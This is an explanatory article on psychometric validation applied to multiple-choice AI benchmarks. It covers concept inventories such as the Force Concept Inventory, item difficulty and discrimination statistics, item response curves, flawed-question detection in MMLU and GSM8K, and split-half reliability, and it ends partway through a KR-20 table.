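# Psychometric validation of multiple-choice benchmarks for AI models

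## What is a validated multiple-choice test?

Psychometrics is the science of using tests to measure attributes that can't be observed directly, such as knowledge, ability and personality. A multiple-choice test is validated when its developers have gathered evidence that its scores support how people use them. The developers interview test-takers, ask experts to review the questions, run trials and compute statistics on the answers. Physics education researchers have done this since the 1980s for a family of short tests, and they use the results to compare teaching methods and universities. Laboratories that build AI models also compare them on multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmark developers usually follow a much shorter procedure.

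### The Force Concept Inventory

The physicists' tests are concept inventories, which are research-based multiple-choice tests of understanding whose wrong options, or distractors, come from common misconceptions. They usually have 20 to 25 questions on a single topic, according to *Do concept inventories actually measure anything?*, a paper from astronomy education research. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), whose questions about force and motion use everyday language. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published the first version, with 29 questions, in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). A 1995 revision removed some ambiguities and increased the number of questions to 30, according to the *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* page on PhysPort, a website that supplies physics teachers with such tests.

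One question describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car and gives five options for the forces between them. The two forces are equal by Newton's third law, but in one distractor the truck exerts the greater force. In regular Arizona high-school classes, 73% of students chose this distractor before the physics course and 66% afterwards. Among students of Wells, one of the test's developers, the share fell from 81% to 3%. Such a wrong answer can help a teacher identify a student's misconception, and Hestenes and colleagues list 28 misconceptions with the options that indicate each.

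About half of the questions come from an earlier test, the Mechanics Diagnostic Test, whose development Halloun and Hestenes (1985) describe in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*. Over three years they gave successive versions to more than 1,000 college students. In the early versions students wrote out their own answers, and the most common misconceptions among those answers became the distractors. Physics professors and graduate students then criticised the drafts, and 11 graduate students took the test and agreed on every correct answer. Halloun and Hestenes also checked the answers of 31 students with top grades for mistakes that the wording might have caused, and found none. Interviews with 22 introductory students showed that they understood the questions and the options. They repeated their written answers almost without exception and could usually give reasons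 for them, which suggests that they had not been guessing.

The FCI itself went through less testing than its forerunner. Hestenes and colleagues thought formal procedures unnecessary because the two designs were so similar, but they interviewed 20 high-school students and 16 graduate students as a precaution. After the interviews, they dropped two questions that people misread more often than not. They also found that one graduate student with a perfect grasp of the physics had missed several questions because of poor English. Students who lacked a Newtonian concept fairly often picked the Newtonian answer for some other reason, so the developers advise treating any score below about 80% as an upper bound on what a student understands.

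Later developers do more of this work before the test exists. Adams and Wieman (2010), in *Development and Validation of Instruments to Measure Learning of Expert-Like Thinking*, set out a procedure in six steps, which they had refined on nine instruments of their own:

1. Find out which ideas teachers of the subject care about. Six to ten experts are usually enough, and an idea that does not come up consistently stays out.
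2. Interview students about those ideas. Patterns normally appear within a dozen interviews; if 20 do not reveal any, the topic is unsuitable.
3. Put open-ended questions to a whole class and sort the written answers by the thinking behind them.
4. Write the multiple-choice questions, taking the options from students' own words where possible.
5. Have experts confirm the correct answers, and watch 20 to 40 students think aloud as they take the test. The interviewer may prompt them to keep talking but may not ask for explanations, because explaining changes how people think.
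6. Give the test to several classes, preferably of a few hundred students or more, and compute statistics, such as the share who answer each question correctly.

Developers usually go through this cycle more than once. Adams and Wieman estimate that the work takes one person with a doctorate about six months, spread over one or two years. They value the interviews more than the statistics because an interview can reveal why a question produces odd results.

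### How AI benchmarks are built and scored

Benchmark makers start from the task and collect questions that seem to belong to it. According to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the questions usually come from existing datasets, experts or crowdsourcing, and experts or crowd workers supply the answer key. The makers often define the ability being tested loosely and rely on a large number of questions to cover it. This routine doesn't require wrong options to match known misconceptions, or require anyone to check how an examinee arrives at the right answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they are readily available.

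*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models and found that 40.0% of the benchmarks used multiple choice for at least some questions, and 18.5% used only multiple choice. A model's score is normally its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

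In a benchmark, the examinee is a model together with its settings. Software called an evaluation harness administers the test by giving the model the questions, extracting its answers and scoring them. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A harness can therefore extract an answer from either the generated text or these probabilities.

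One way to get a model's answer is to let it write a reply and then search the reply for a letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a typical setup. The software tries five text patterns in order, including "the answer is" followed by a letter. A second language model then reads the reply, and any letter it returns overrides the result of the pattern search.

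The other way ignores the written reply and reads the probabilities. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) takes the model's raw values for the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should begin, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw values are *z*(A) to *z*(D), the probability of A is

*p*(A) = exp *z*(A) / [exp *z*(A) + exp *z*(B) + exp *z*(C) + exp *z*(D)].

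Raw values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, and the harness records A. One letter always has the highest probability, so a model tested this way never fails to answer, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. A student, by contrast, can leave a question blank.

Some harnesses score the full text of each option instead of its letter. They add up the log probabilities of the option's tokens and choose the option with the highest total. Every additional token lowers the total, so short options have an advantage, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains. Many harnesses compensate by dividing the total by the option's length.

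The choice of method often depends on access to the model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, used option probabilities for models with publicly downloadable weights and written answers for closed commercial models, whose probabilities were unavailable. Two models in the same results may therefore have taken the test under different set-ups, which can change scores greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% under three set-ups and 21.1% under a fourth, on the same questions.

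### The response matrix and the true score

Whatever the method, the result for each question is a 1 or a 0. Put the examinees in rows and the questions in columns, and these results form a response matrix. Here is an invented one for three models and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
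| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Share correct | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% | |

A published ranking normally keeps only the last column. The rest of the matrix shows that models B and C have equal scores but fail on different questions, and that questions 1 and 4 don't separate these three models. Almost every check that psychometricians run on a test needs the full matrix. Nobody can recover the answers to single questions from average scores, such as those for 4,395 models and 19 benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The Council of Europe's *Classical Test Theory* also recommends storing the option that each examinee chose, so that an analyst can later apply a different scoring rule or study the distractors.

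Classical test theory, the older of the two main frameworks in psychometrics, starts from the observation that a person who takes the same test again under similar conditions will probably not get exactly the same score. Imagine a very long series of such repetitions, with no learning in between. The average over the series is the person's true score, and the distance from it on any one occasion is error:

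observed score = true score + error.

No one ever sees the true score, but the equation has consequences that people can test. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, derives them from a model in which error does not depend on the true score. The variance of observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, a measure of spread) is then the variance of true scores plus the variance of error. Reliability is the share that belongs to true scores:

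reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain no noise. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true score, equals the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of measurement is 3 points.

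Lewis also warns that a test's reliability depends on the population taking it. Suppose a second group takes the same test with the same 3-point error, but its scores have a smaller standard deviation of 5. Reliability in that group is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. This matters for AI models because the interesting comparisons are usually among a few strong models with similar scores. A coefficient from a broad mixture of weak and strong models would overstate the benchmark's reliability in that narrower group.

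### Reliable but not valid

A "true score" is only a long-run average, and that average can be perfectly stable even when the test measures the wrong thing. Reliability and validity are therefore separate properties. The California State Personnel Board summarizes reliability as consistency when the testing procedure is repeated. The American professional associations for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use (discussed in Shepard, 2016).

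A test can give reliable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. According to Adams and Wieman, every expert who reviewed one question from a genetics inventory found its wording and options appropriate. But when the developers interviewed students, some reached the correct answer without any reasoning about genetics, so the developers had to reword the question. If an entire test were made of such questions, students who were good at spotting the likely option would consistently outscore the rest. The scores would be highly reliable, but a teacher who read them as knowledge of genetics would be mistaken. Retesting would not reveal the mistake, because this skill is part of each student's true score.

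Validity applies to a particular use of a test, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. PhysPort warns that a translation of an inventory may not be valid in another language and culture. Under the standards that the California board summarises, whoever adopts a test for a new purpose is responsible for providing new evidence. The evidence for the FCI's validity concerns students, so giving the test to a language model would be a new use.

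### Comparing across laboratories

When people compare models from different laboratories on the same benchmark, they interpret a gap in scores as a difference in ability. Physics education researchers make the same kind of inference about classes at different institutions. PhysPort cites an analysis of FCI results from 31,000 students in 450 college classes, in which courses with interactive teaching achieved on average 39% of the possible improvement and traditional lectures achieved 22%. That difference would mean little if the questions were faulty, if scores varied widely from one sitting to the next, or if the pattern held at only one university.

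Researchers guard against these failures with three checks. The first is question statistics, which show whether each question separates strong examinees from weak ones. The second is consistency, such as the agreement between two halves of a test or between two sittings, which indicates how much of a score is error. The third is whether other researchers can reproduce the results elsewhere. PhysPort gives its highest rating only to tests that several research groups have studied at several institutions, and the published studies of the FCI cover more than 70 institutions. Similarly, a second laboratory that runs the same model on the same benchmark questions with its own harness should get the same score.

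## Does each question do its job?

A bad question adds noise to the total score, and a very bad one lowers the scores of the examinees who know most. Physics education researchers look for such questions in the response matrix by computing three statistics for each question and one for the whole test. For a small class, this is easy to do by hand.

### Four statistics for six examinees

Here is an invented response matrix, with the three question statistics in the bottom rows:

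| Examinee | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item difficulty | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |
| Discrimination index | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | |
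| Correlation with the other four | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 | |

Item difficulty is the share of examinees who answer the question correctly:

*P* = number of correct answers / number of examinees.

Despite the name, a higher value means an easier question. Question 1 is the easiest here and question 4 the hardest.

The discrimination index compares the examinees with the highest total scores to those with the lowest:

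*D* = *P*(upper group) − *P*(lower group).

*D* runs from −1 to 1. In the table, the upper group is A and B, and the lower group is E and F. A and B both answer question 4 correctly while E and F both miss it, so *D* is 1. On question 5 the pattern reverses, and *D* is −1.

In *The Design and Validation of the Quantum Mechanics Conceptual Survey*, McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2010) found recommended group sizes ranging from 21% to 50% of the class and chose 27%. Smaller groups are further apart in ability and usually give higher values, so the same cutoff is harder to meet when the class is split in half.

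The item-total correlation uses every examinee instead of only the extremes. For right-or-wrong questions it is also called the point-biserial coefficient:

*r* = [*M*(right) − *M*(wrong)] × √(*P*(1 − *P*)) / *s*.

*M*(right) is the mean total score of the examinees who answered the question correctly, *M*(wrong) is the mean for the others, and *s* is the standard deviation of the total scores. This version is biased upward because the total includes the question itself. In a test of *K* unrelated, equally difficult questions, each would still have a correlation of 1/√*K* with the total, which is 0.29 for 12 questions and 0.20 for 24. The remedy is to correlate the question with the score on the other questions, as *Validation of a Conceptual Assessment Tool in E&M II* (2014) did for an electrodynamics test.

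For question 5, the scores on the other four questions are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1.49. The three examinees who got it right average 1 on those four questions, and the three who got it wrong average 3.67. Half the class answered correctly, so the square root is 0.5, and

*r* = (1 − 3.67) × 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ −0.89.

Leaving question 5 in the total would have softened this to −0.78.

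Ferguson's delta describes the whole test. It measures how widely the total scores spread over the possible range:

δ = (*N*² − Σ*f*²) / (*N*² − *N*²/(*K* + 1)).

*N* is the number of examinees, *K* the number of questions and *f* the number of examinees with a particular score; the sum covers every score from 0 to *K*. If you draw one examinee at random and then draw again from the full group, delta is the chance that the two scores differ, divided by the highest chance that a test of this length allows. It is 0 if everyone has the same score and 1 if every possible score is equally common. In the table, two examinees have 4 points, two have 3, one has 2 and one has 1, so delta is (36 − 10) / (36 − 6), or 0.87.

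The strongest examinees all missed question 5 and the weakest all got it right, which is what a wrong answer key would produce. Suppose A, B and C all chose the same option and that option is correct. With a corrected key, the scores become 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the correlation becomes +0.89. C and D, who had tied on 3 points, are now two points apart. The faulty key had also lowered KR-20, a measure of the test's internal consistency, to 0.06.

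This pattern is neater than any real examinees would produce. On the first four questions, anyone who answers a harder question correctly also answers every easier one correctly. Six examinees are also far too few. If three of the six got question 5 right by luck, they would be the three weakest one time in 20, so a benchmark with thousands of questions would contain many such accidents. EdTech Books' *Item Statistics and Analysis* gives 100 to 200 respondents as the commonly cited minimum for basic statistics like these.

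### Two physics inventories

The Relativity Concept Inventory has 24 questions on special relativity. Aslanides and Savage (2013), in *The Relativity Concept Inventory*, reported results from 63 students at the Australian National University who had just been taught the subject for three weeks. The Quantum Mechanics Conceptual Survey has 12 questions, and McKagan and colleagues analysed the answers of 370 students at the end of five modern-physics courses. The table compares both tests with customary cutoffs, which Aslanides and Savage took from Ding and Beichner (2009), *Approaches to data analysis of multiple-choice questions*.

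| Statistic | Customary range | Relativity inventory | Quantum survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean item difficulty | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mean discrimination index | at least 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mean item-total correlation | at least 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Ferguson's delta | at least 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The cutoffs are conventions, and other physicists use looser ones. According to *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a discrimination index above 0.2 is enough for a concept inventory, and item difficulty should be between 0.2 and 0.8. The same paper notes that few of the many studies that use the Force Concept Inventory report statistics for individual questions. One study that did tested 2,800 American students before their course. Five questions fell outside the difficulty range, and none had a discrimination index below 0.2.

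The relativity inventory fails on one line of the table. Its mean discrimination index is 0.24, and five of its 24 questions have an index of zero or less. Aslanides and Savage attribute this partly to an easy test and a strong class. Easy questions do limit the index. If 98% of a class answers a question correctly and the index compares the top and bottom quarters, as it did here, then *D* cannot exceed 0.08, even when every wrong answer comes from the bottom quarter. The five questions had a mean difficulty of 0.85, which fits this explanation, but the hardest had a difficulty of about 0.52, which left ample room for the two groups to differ. The class was also small. A quarter of 63 students is about 16, so a single answer changes the index by 0.06.

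Aslanides and Savage recommended dropping only one of the five, question 24, on the equivalence of mass and energy. Besides having zero discrimination, it was the only question on which the class did worse after the teaching than before. After controlling for overall ability, they also found that answers to it correlated negatively with answers to an apparently unrelated question about causality. Dropping it would leave the inventory with no question on mass and energy.

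Delta can be 0.96 even though the questions discriminate poorly, because it only measures whether scores differ, and scores can differ by chance. A large class that answered 24 true-or-false questions by tossing coins would reach a delta of about 0.92, and with 12 questions it would still reach 0.91. Both values pass the customary cutoff of 0.9. Aslanides and Savage read the high delta as a sign that the inventory's discrimination is adequate, but it is weak evidence that the questions separate strong students from weak ones. The mean item-total correlation of 0.36 is better evidence, since 24 unrelated questions would give only about 0.20.

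In the quantum survey, questions 8 and 11 both have a discrimination index of 0.19, but question 8 is much more suspicious. Question 11 was so easy, with 91% correct, that its index could not have exceeded 0.33 with top and bottom groups of 27% each. Question 8, with 77% correct, could have reached 0.85. It also has the lowest item-total correlation in the survey, 0.19, which a question on such a short test can reach simply because its own score counts toward the total.

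### Difficulties and chosen options

Test developers look at the difficulty of every question because very different tests can have the same average. An average difficulty of 0.6 could come from ten questions that 60% of the class answers correctly, or from six that everyone answers correctly and four that nobody does. In the second case, everyone gets the same score. Wilcox and Pollock (2015), in *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics*, give the usual target for a single question as halfway between a perfect result and the result of random guessing, which is 62.5% for four options. A question has the most room to discriminate at that difficulty, but not every question will hit the target, so they accept 30% to 90%.

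Varying the difficulty of questions within that range also helps, because each question distinguishes best among examinees whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the table of six examinees, question 1 separates F from everyone else, and question 4 separates A and B from C. If every question had the same difficulty as question 1, the strongest examinees would be tied.

Developers also look at which options people choose, because right-or-wrong scores don't show whether the wrong answers cluster on one distractor or spread across all of them. The University of Delaware's *ITEMAL*, a program for analysing test questions, lists the share of students who chose each option and their mean total score. If the highest mean is for an option marked wrong in the answer key, the key is the first thing to check. If the best students split between two options, the wording may allow both.

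The Real Statistics tutorial *Item Analysis Interpretation* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that no wrong option should attract half of the answers and no option should attract fewer than 5%. Question 11 of the quantum survey has four distractors that fail the second part of this rule, each chosen by 1% to 3% of students. The first part suits ordinary exams better than concept inventories. The Force Concept Inventory's truck-and-car question breaks it by design, since one distractor attracted most students before their course.

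Question 10 of the quantum survey shows that a sound question can produce statistics that suggest a wrong answer key. Only 27% of students answered it correctly, while 34% chose the same wrong option. Its discrimination index is 0.28, and students did no better on it after the course than before. The key is correct, but the question asks how the wavelength of a particle relates to its potential energy, which most courses and textbooks barely cover. Only 15% of graduate students correctly answered an earlier, harder version. Students did significantly better on that version in one course where the lecturer had stressed the idea. McKagan and colleagues kept the question because it reveals a gap in teaching that a little instruction could close.

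### Flawed questions in AI benchmarks

The same statistics apply to a benchmark, with models in place of students. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to search for faulty questions. It starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its mean score.

Suppose two models both answer 70% of the questions correctly, but not the same ones. A ranking by mean score treats them as equally able. Anyone who relies on that ranking assumes that the score is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything the answers can reveal about ability. The three-step argument that follows also assumes that, among models of equal ability, a right answer to one question does not make a right answer to another any more likely.

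1. Take two sets of answers that differ only in a swap. In one, question *j* is right and question *k* is wrong; in the other it is the reverse. The scores are equal, so the relative probability of the two sets must be the same at every level of ability. That relative probability is the odds of a right answer on *j* divided by the odds on *k*.
2. If this ratio is constant for every pair of questions, all questions must follow curves of one shape, shifted only by their difficulty. This is the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *z*))), where θ is the ability of the model and *z* the difficulty of the question.
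3. Every such curve rises with ability. Models that tend to do well on *j* therefore also tend to do well on *k*, and across the models the two questions cannot have a negative correlation. Each question must also correlate positively with the total score.

The correlation between two questions has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*, where *a* is the share of models that get both right, *b* the share that get only the first right, *c* the share that get only the second right, and *d* the share that get both wrong. In the table of six examinees, every examinee gets exactly one of questions 3 and 5 right, so *a* and *d* are both zero and the correlation is −1.

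Truong and colleagues took models' answers to nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, with 40 to 91 models per benchmark. They estimated each question's average correlation with the other questions in the same benchmark. They then gave the 50 questions with the lowest averages in each benchmark to reviewers, who included two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. In the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers found substantive flaws in 42 of the 50 questions (84%).

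That figure is the highest of nine results and covers only the most suspicious questions, so it doesn't estimate how many questions in a benchmark are bad. How much it shows also depends on how many flaws a random sample would contain. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, allows a rough comparison. An earlier review labelled 88 of 997 questions in it (9%) as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. When Truong and colleagues also counted faults in the automatic grading, they found problems with about 30 of the first 100.

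Seven of the nine benchmarks are multiple choice. They include four sets from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The reviewers found several kinds of flaw in them:

- Wrong answer keys. In one econometrics question the key defines a parsimonious model, meaning one with as few variables as possible, as a model that "includes too many variables".
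- More than one correct option. A question asks for the factors of 36 − 9*x*², and three of the four options multiply out to exactly that.
- Missing information. One question asks about "an identical situation to that of question 21" without supplying question 21, and some medical questions refer to photographs or charts that the model never receives.
- Copying errors. Software that read a scanned Thai exam mistook the numeral seven for the similar-looking three, which removed the correct answer from the options.
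- Answers that depend on place, date or custom. A medical question may ask for the "second most common" condition without naming a country or year. In the Thai exam, a doctor hurrying to an emergency hears the national anthem, for which everyone is expected to stand still. The key wants the doctor to run by a route where nobody can see.

The other two benchmarks take free answers, and many of their faults lie in the grading. On one GSM8K problem, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the problem gave prices in dollars and cents. Of the flawed problems among the first 100, 93% had grading faults. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses heavy slang to ask for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that wrote about actual birds got better marks than models that understood the slang. Multiple-choice benchmarks avoid these faults, though the harness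 can still misread the letter a model chose.

### Why a negative correlation is only a reason to look

The derivation by Truong and colleagues assumes that the question is sound and that the mean score completely captures a single ability. A negative correlation contradicts this combination, so the question may be flawed, or the assumption of a single ability may be wrong.

A well-written question can correlate negatively with the total score when models in the sample that are stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in another. Suppose a benchmark mixes mathematics with Thai, and half of the models had extra training in mathematics while the other half had extra training in Thai. Models that do well on the mathematics questions will then tend to do badly on the Thai ones. If most questions are about mathematics, every Thai question may correlate negatively with the total. A benchmark can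 measure several abilities without this effect. Truong and colleagues show that the correlations stay positive if the abilities rise and fall together across the models and greater ability never makes a correct answer less likely.

A sound question can also look faulty by chance. The Thai exam had 560 questions but only 40 models. With 40 independent examinees, a true correlation of zero will often be measured as anything from −0.3 to 0.3, and related models provide less information than independent ones. Truong and colleagues found that their lists of suspect questions became more accurate as they added more models and more varied ones.

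A question can have a positive correlation and still be faulty. In a comparison with the earlier GSM8K labels, no single statistic found all the faulty questions. If a question lacks the chart it refers to, strong and weak models may all be guessing, and the correlation will be near zero instead of negative. Models can also get some questions right without knowing the answer. Many models favour "All of the above", which was usually correct in the MMLU subjects that the reviewers checked, and this preference produced unusually good results on hard questions.

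A reviewer still has to read the questions, but ranking them by the statistic reduces the number to read from several hundred or several thousand to 50.

### Response curves and the shortage of hard questions

Like reliability, item difficulty and discrimination depend on the group that took the test. Wilcox and Pollock call this a significant drawback of classical test theory. Item response theory tries to describe each question independently of the group by fitting a curve that gives the chance of a right answer at every level of ability.

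Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, used a curve with four parameters:

probability of a right answer = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

θ is again the ability of the model. The parameter *b* is the question's difficulty, and here a higher value means a harder question, the reverse of item difficulty in classical test theory. The parameter *a* sets how steeply the curve rises, *c* is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, for example by guessing, and *d* is the highest chance that even a very strong model can reach. A value of *d* well below 1 may point to a question without a clear answer.

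A model with ability 0 correctly answers a question with *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.95 33% of the time. That rises to 60% at ability 1, 87% at ability 2, 94% at ability 3 and 95% at ability 4. The question therefore separates models with abilities 0, 1 and 2 well, but hardly separates those with abilities 3 and 4. Once examinees are far above the level of a question, further ability no longer shows in their answers, which is called a ceiling effect.

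Zhou and colleagues fitted such curves to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, using the answers of 12 models. Four of the benchmarks, with 24,577 questions in total, are purely multiple choice, one is mixed and the other six take free answers. Even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0, so most comparisons among the leading models are on the flat top of the curve. Three of the four multiple-choice benchmarks were the easiest of the 11: MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text) and ARC-C (which contains science questions). The fourth, GPQA Diamond, contains graduate-level science questions and was the third hardest.

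When Zhou and colleagues picked the 1,000 questions with the steepest curves (the highest *a*) and compared only the strong models, all of them got the same score. These questions separated strong models from weak ones sharply, but at an ability level well below that of every strong model. They then selected 1,000 questions by Fisher information, which measures how much an answer reveals about ability at a given level. The resulting ranking of the strong models agreed far better with human preferences than the ranking from all the questions did. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.24 to 0.90. A high average discrimination can therefore be misleading for AI benchmarks, because questions have to discriminate at the level of the models that people want to compare.

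The estimates rest on little data, since the method derives four parameters for each question from just 12 right-or-wrong answers. Twelve answers can form at most 4,096 patterns, so many of the 41,871 questions must share a pattern. The method receives only a question's identity and the answers to it, so any difference it finds between two questions with the same pattern is an accident of the fitting. The parameter *c* depends mostly on weak models, and the sample included only four. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting the curves on random subsets of the questions, and the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't show whether another 12 would give similar estimates.

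The shortage of hard questions is more credible than any single curve because it also appears in the raw results, where strong models answer most of these questions correctly. Stronger models have since replaced DeepSeek-V3 and the other models in the study, so the shortage has presumably grown.

A much larger sample appeared in November 2026. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted curves to MMLU with records from 6,544 models, separately for each of the 57 subjects. Their curves have only a difficulty and a slope, and most of their data are the probabilities that models assigned to the correct option instead of ones and zeros. The subjects differ enormously. These are the three with the highest mean slope and the three with the lowest:

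| Subject | Questions | Mean slope | Questions with zero slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 1.93 | 5 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 1.88 | 97 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 1.87 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.24 | 58 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.17 | 46 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.16 | 121 |

Suppose a model's ability rises from half a standard deviation below a question's difficulty to half a standard deviation above it. If the question has the mean slope for government and politics, the model's expected score on it rises from 16% to 84%. With the mean slope for high school mathematics, the expected score rises only from 47% to 53%.

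Some of the mathematics questions are surely bad, since the reviewers for Truong and colleagues found wrong answer keys in both high school mathematics and abstract algebra. Takayama and Shimizu also did not allow negative slopes, so a question that strong models tend to miss is grouped with the zero slopes and can't be distinguished from a question unrelated to ability. But the flat curves could also be due to the models tested. Nearly all the records come from an archived leaderboard, and the mathematics questions were hard for the models on it. In high school mathematics, the typical difficulty was 2.3 standard deviations above the average model. When most examinees are guessing, the curve is flat whatever the quality of the question. A single ability also fits the three mathematics subjects worse than the other three, with the strongest common factor accounting for 21% to 28% of the variation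 in answers, against 61% to 64%. The same questions might well be informative for stronger models, but nobody can settle this without testing those models.

### Questions that everyone answers correctly

At the other end of the scale, every model answers the question correctly. Such a question has a discrimination index of zero, and its item-total correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. The question is useless for ranking models, but a test can also be used to check whether examinees have mastered what they are supposed to know.

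In physics courses, successful teaching can lower a question's discrimination index. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) followed three groups of students at a Norwegian university and divided each into halves to compute the index. In two of the groups, the number of questions with an index below 0.3 rose to 15 and 11 out of 30 after the course, although the questions were the same. A likely reason is that more of the weaker students could now answer them.

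McKagan and colleagues kept question 11 of the quantum survey, which 91% of students answered correctly, because lecturers consider its topic, the link between a wave function and probability, very important, and only 51% had answered correctly before the course. Adams and Wieman had argued that a test of a course's effectiveness needs such questions. But a high share of correct answers does not prove understanding. In interviews, nearly all the students simply recited a memorised phrase, that the probability is the square of the wave function. Aslanides and Savage tried to distinguish understanding from memorisation by asking students how confident they were. On two questions about the constant speed of light, most students were right and confident, which suggests mastery. On two questions about time dilation, most were right but less confident, which may mean that they had memorised the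 answer.

The same distinction applies to a benchmark. A laboratory comparing two models on medicine can drop the questions that both always answer correctly. But a hospital checking whether a model recognises a dangerous drug combination should keep the questions that test this, even if models always answer them correctly, and a single new failure on one would be important.

A mastery test needs sound questions even more than a ranking test does. When models score near the maximum, they give few wrong answers, and flawed questions can account for a large share of them. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared on the original set, but ranked second after reviewers revised the questions.

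## What does split-half reliability say about a benchmark?

An examinee's score depends partly on luck, even when every question on the test is sound, because another set of equally good questions would have suited that examinee slightly better or worse. Test developers could measure this luck by writing a second test and giving it to the same people, but that is expensive. Instead, they can divide the existing test into two halves, score each separately and check whether the same examinees do well on both. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the two half-scores across examinees.

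### From half a test to a whole one

Take the six invented examinees from the previous section and leave out question 5, the one with the faulty key. Questions 1 and 3 can form one half and questions 2 and 4 the other:

| Examinee | Questions 1 and 3 | Questions 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.82. But this is the reliability of a test with two questions, and the real test has four. Longer tests are more reliable because lucky and unlucky questions partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this, and it takes three steps to derive:

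1. Suppose both halves measure the same true score, with variance *T*, and each half adds its own independent error, with variance *E*. The correlation between the halves is then *r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*).
2. Add the halves together. Each examinee's true score doubles, so its variance becomes 4*T*. The errors are independent, so their variance only doubles, to 2*E*.
3. The reliability of the whole test is therefore 4*T* / (4*T* + 2*E*), which equals 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

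With *r* = 0.82 the result is 0.90. The same reasoning gives the reliability of a test *n* times as long as the original:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The result depends on how you divide the test, which is a weakness of this method. Putting questions 1 and 2 in one half and questions 3 and 4 in the other gives a correlation of 0.61 and a corrected value of 0.76. The only other division, 1 and 4 against 2 and 3, gives 0.77 and 0.87.

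### KR-20

In 1937, Kuder and Richardson published a formula that doesn't require choosing a split. KR-20, named after its number in their paper, needs only the difficulty of each question and the variance of the total scores:

KR-20 = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*P*(1 − *P*) / *s*²).

*K* is again the number of questions, *P* is the item difficulty and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. *P*(1 − *P*) is the variance of the scores on a single question. If the questions were uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the question variances, and KR-20 would be 0. When the same examinees tend to succeed on many questions, the variance of the total scores exceeds that sum and KR-20 rises.

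Here is the calculation for three versions of the invented test:

| Version | Σ*P*(1 − *P*) | Variance of total scores | KR-20 |
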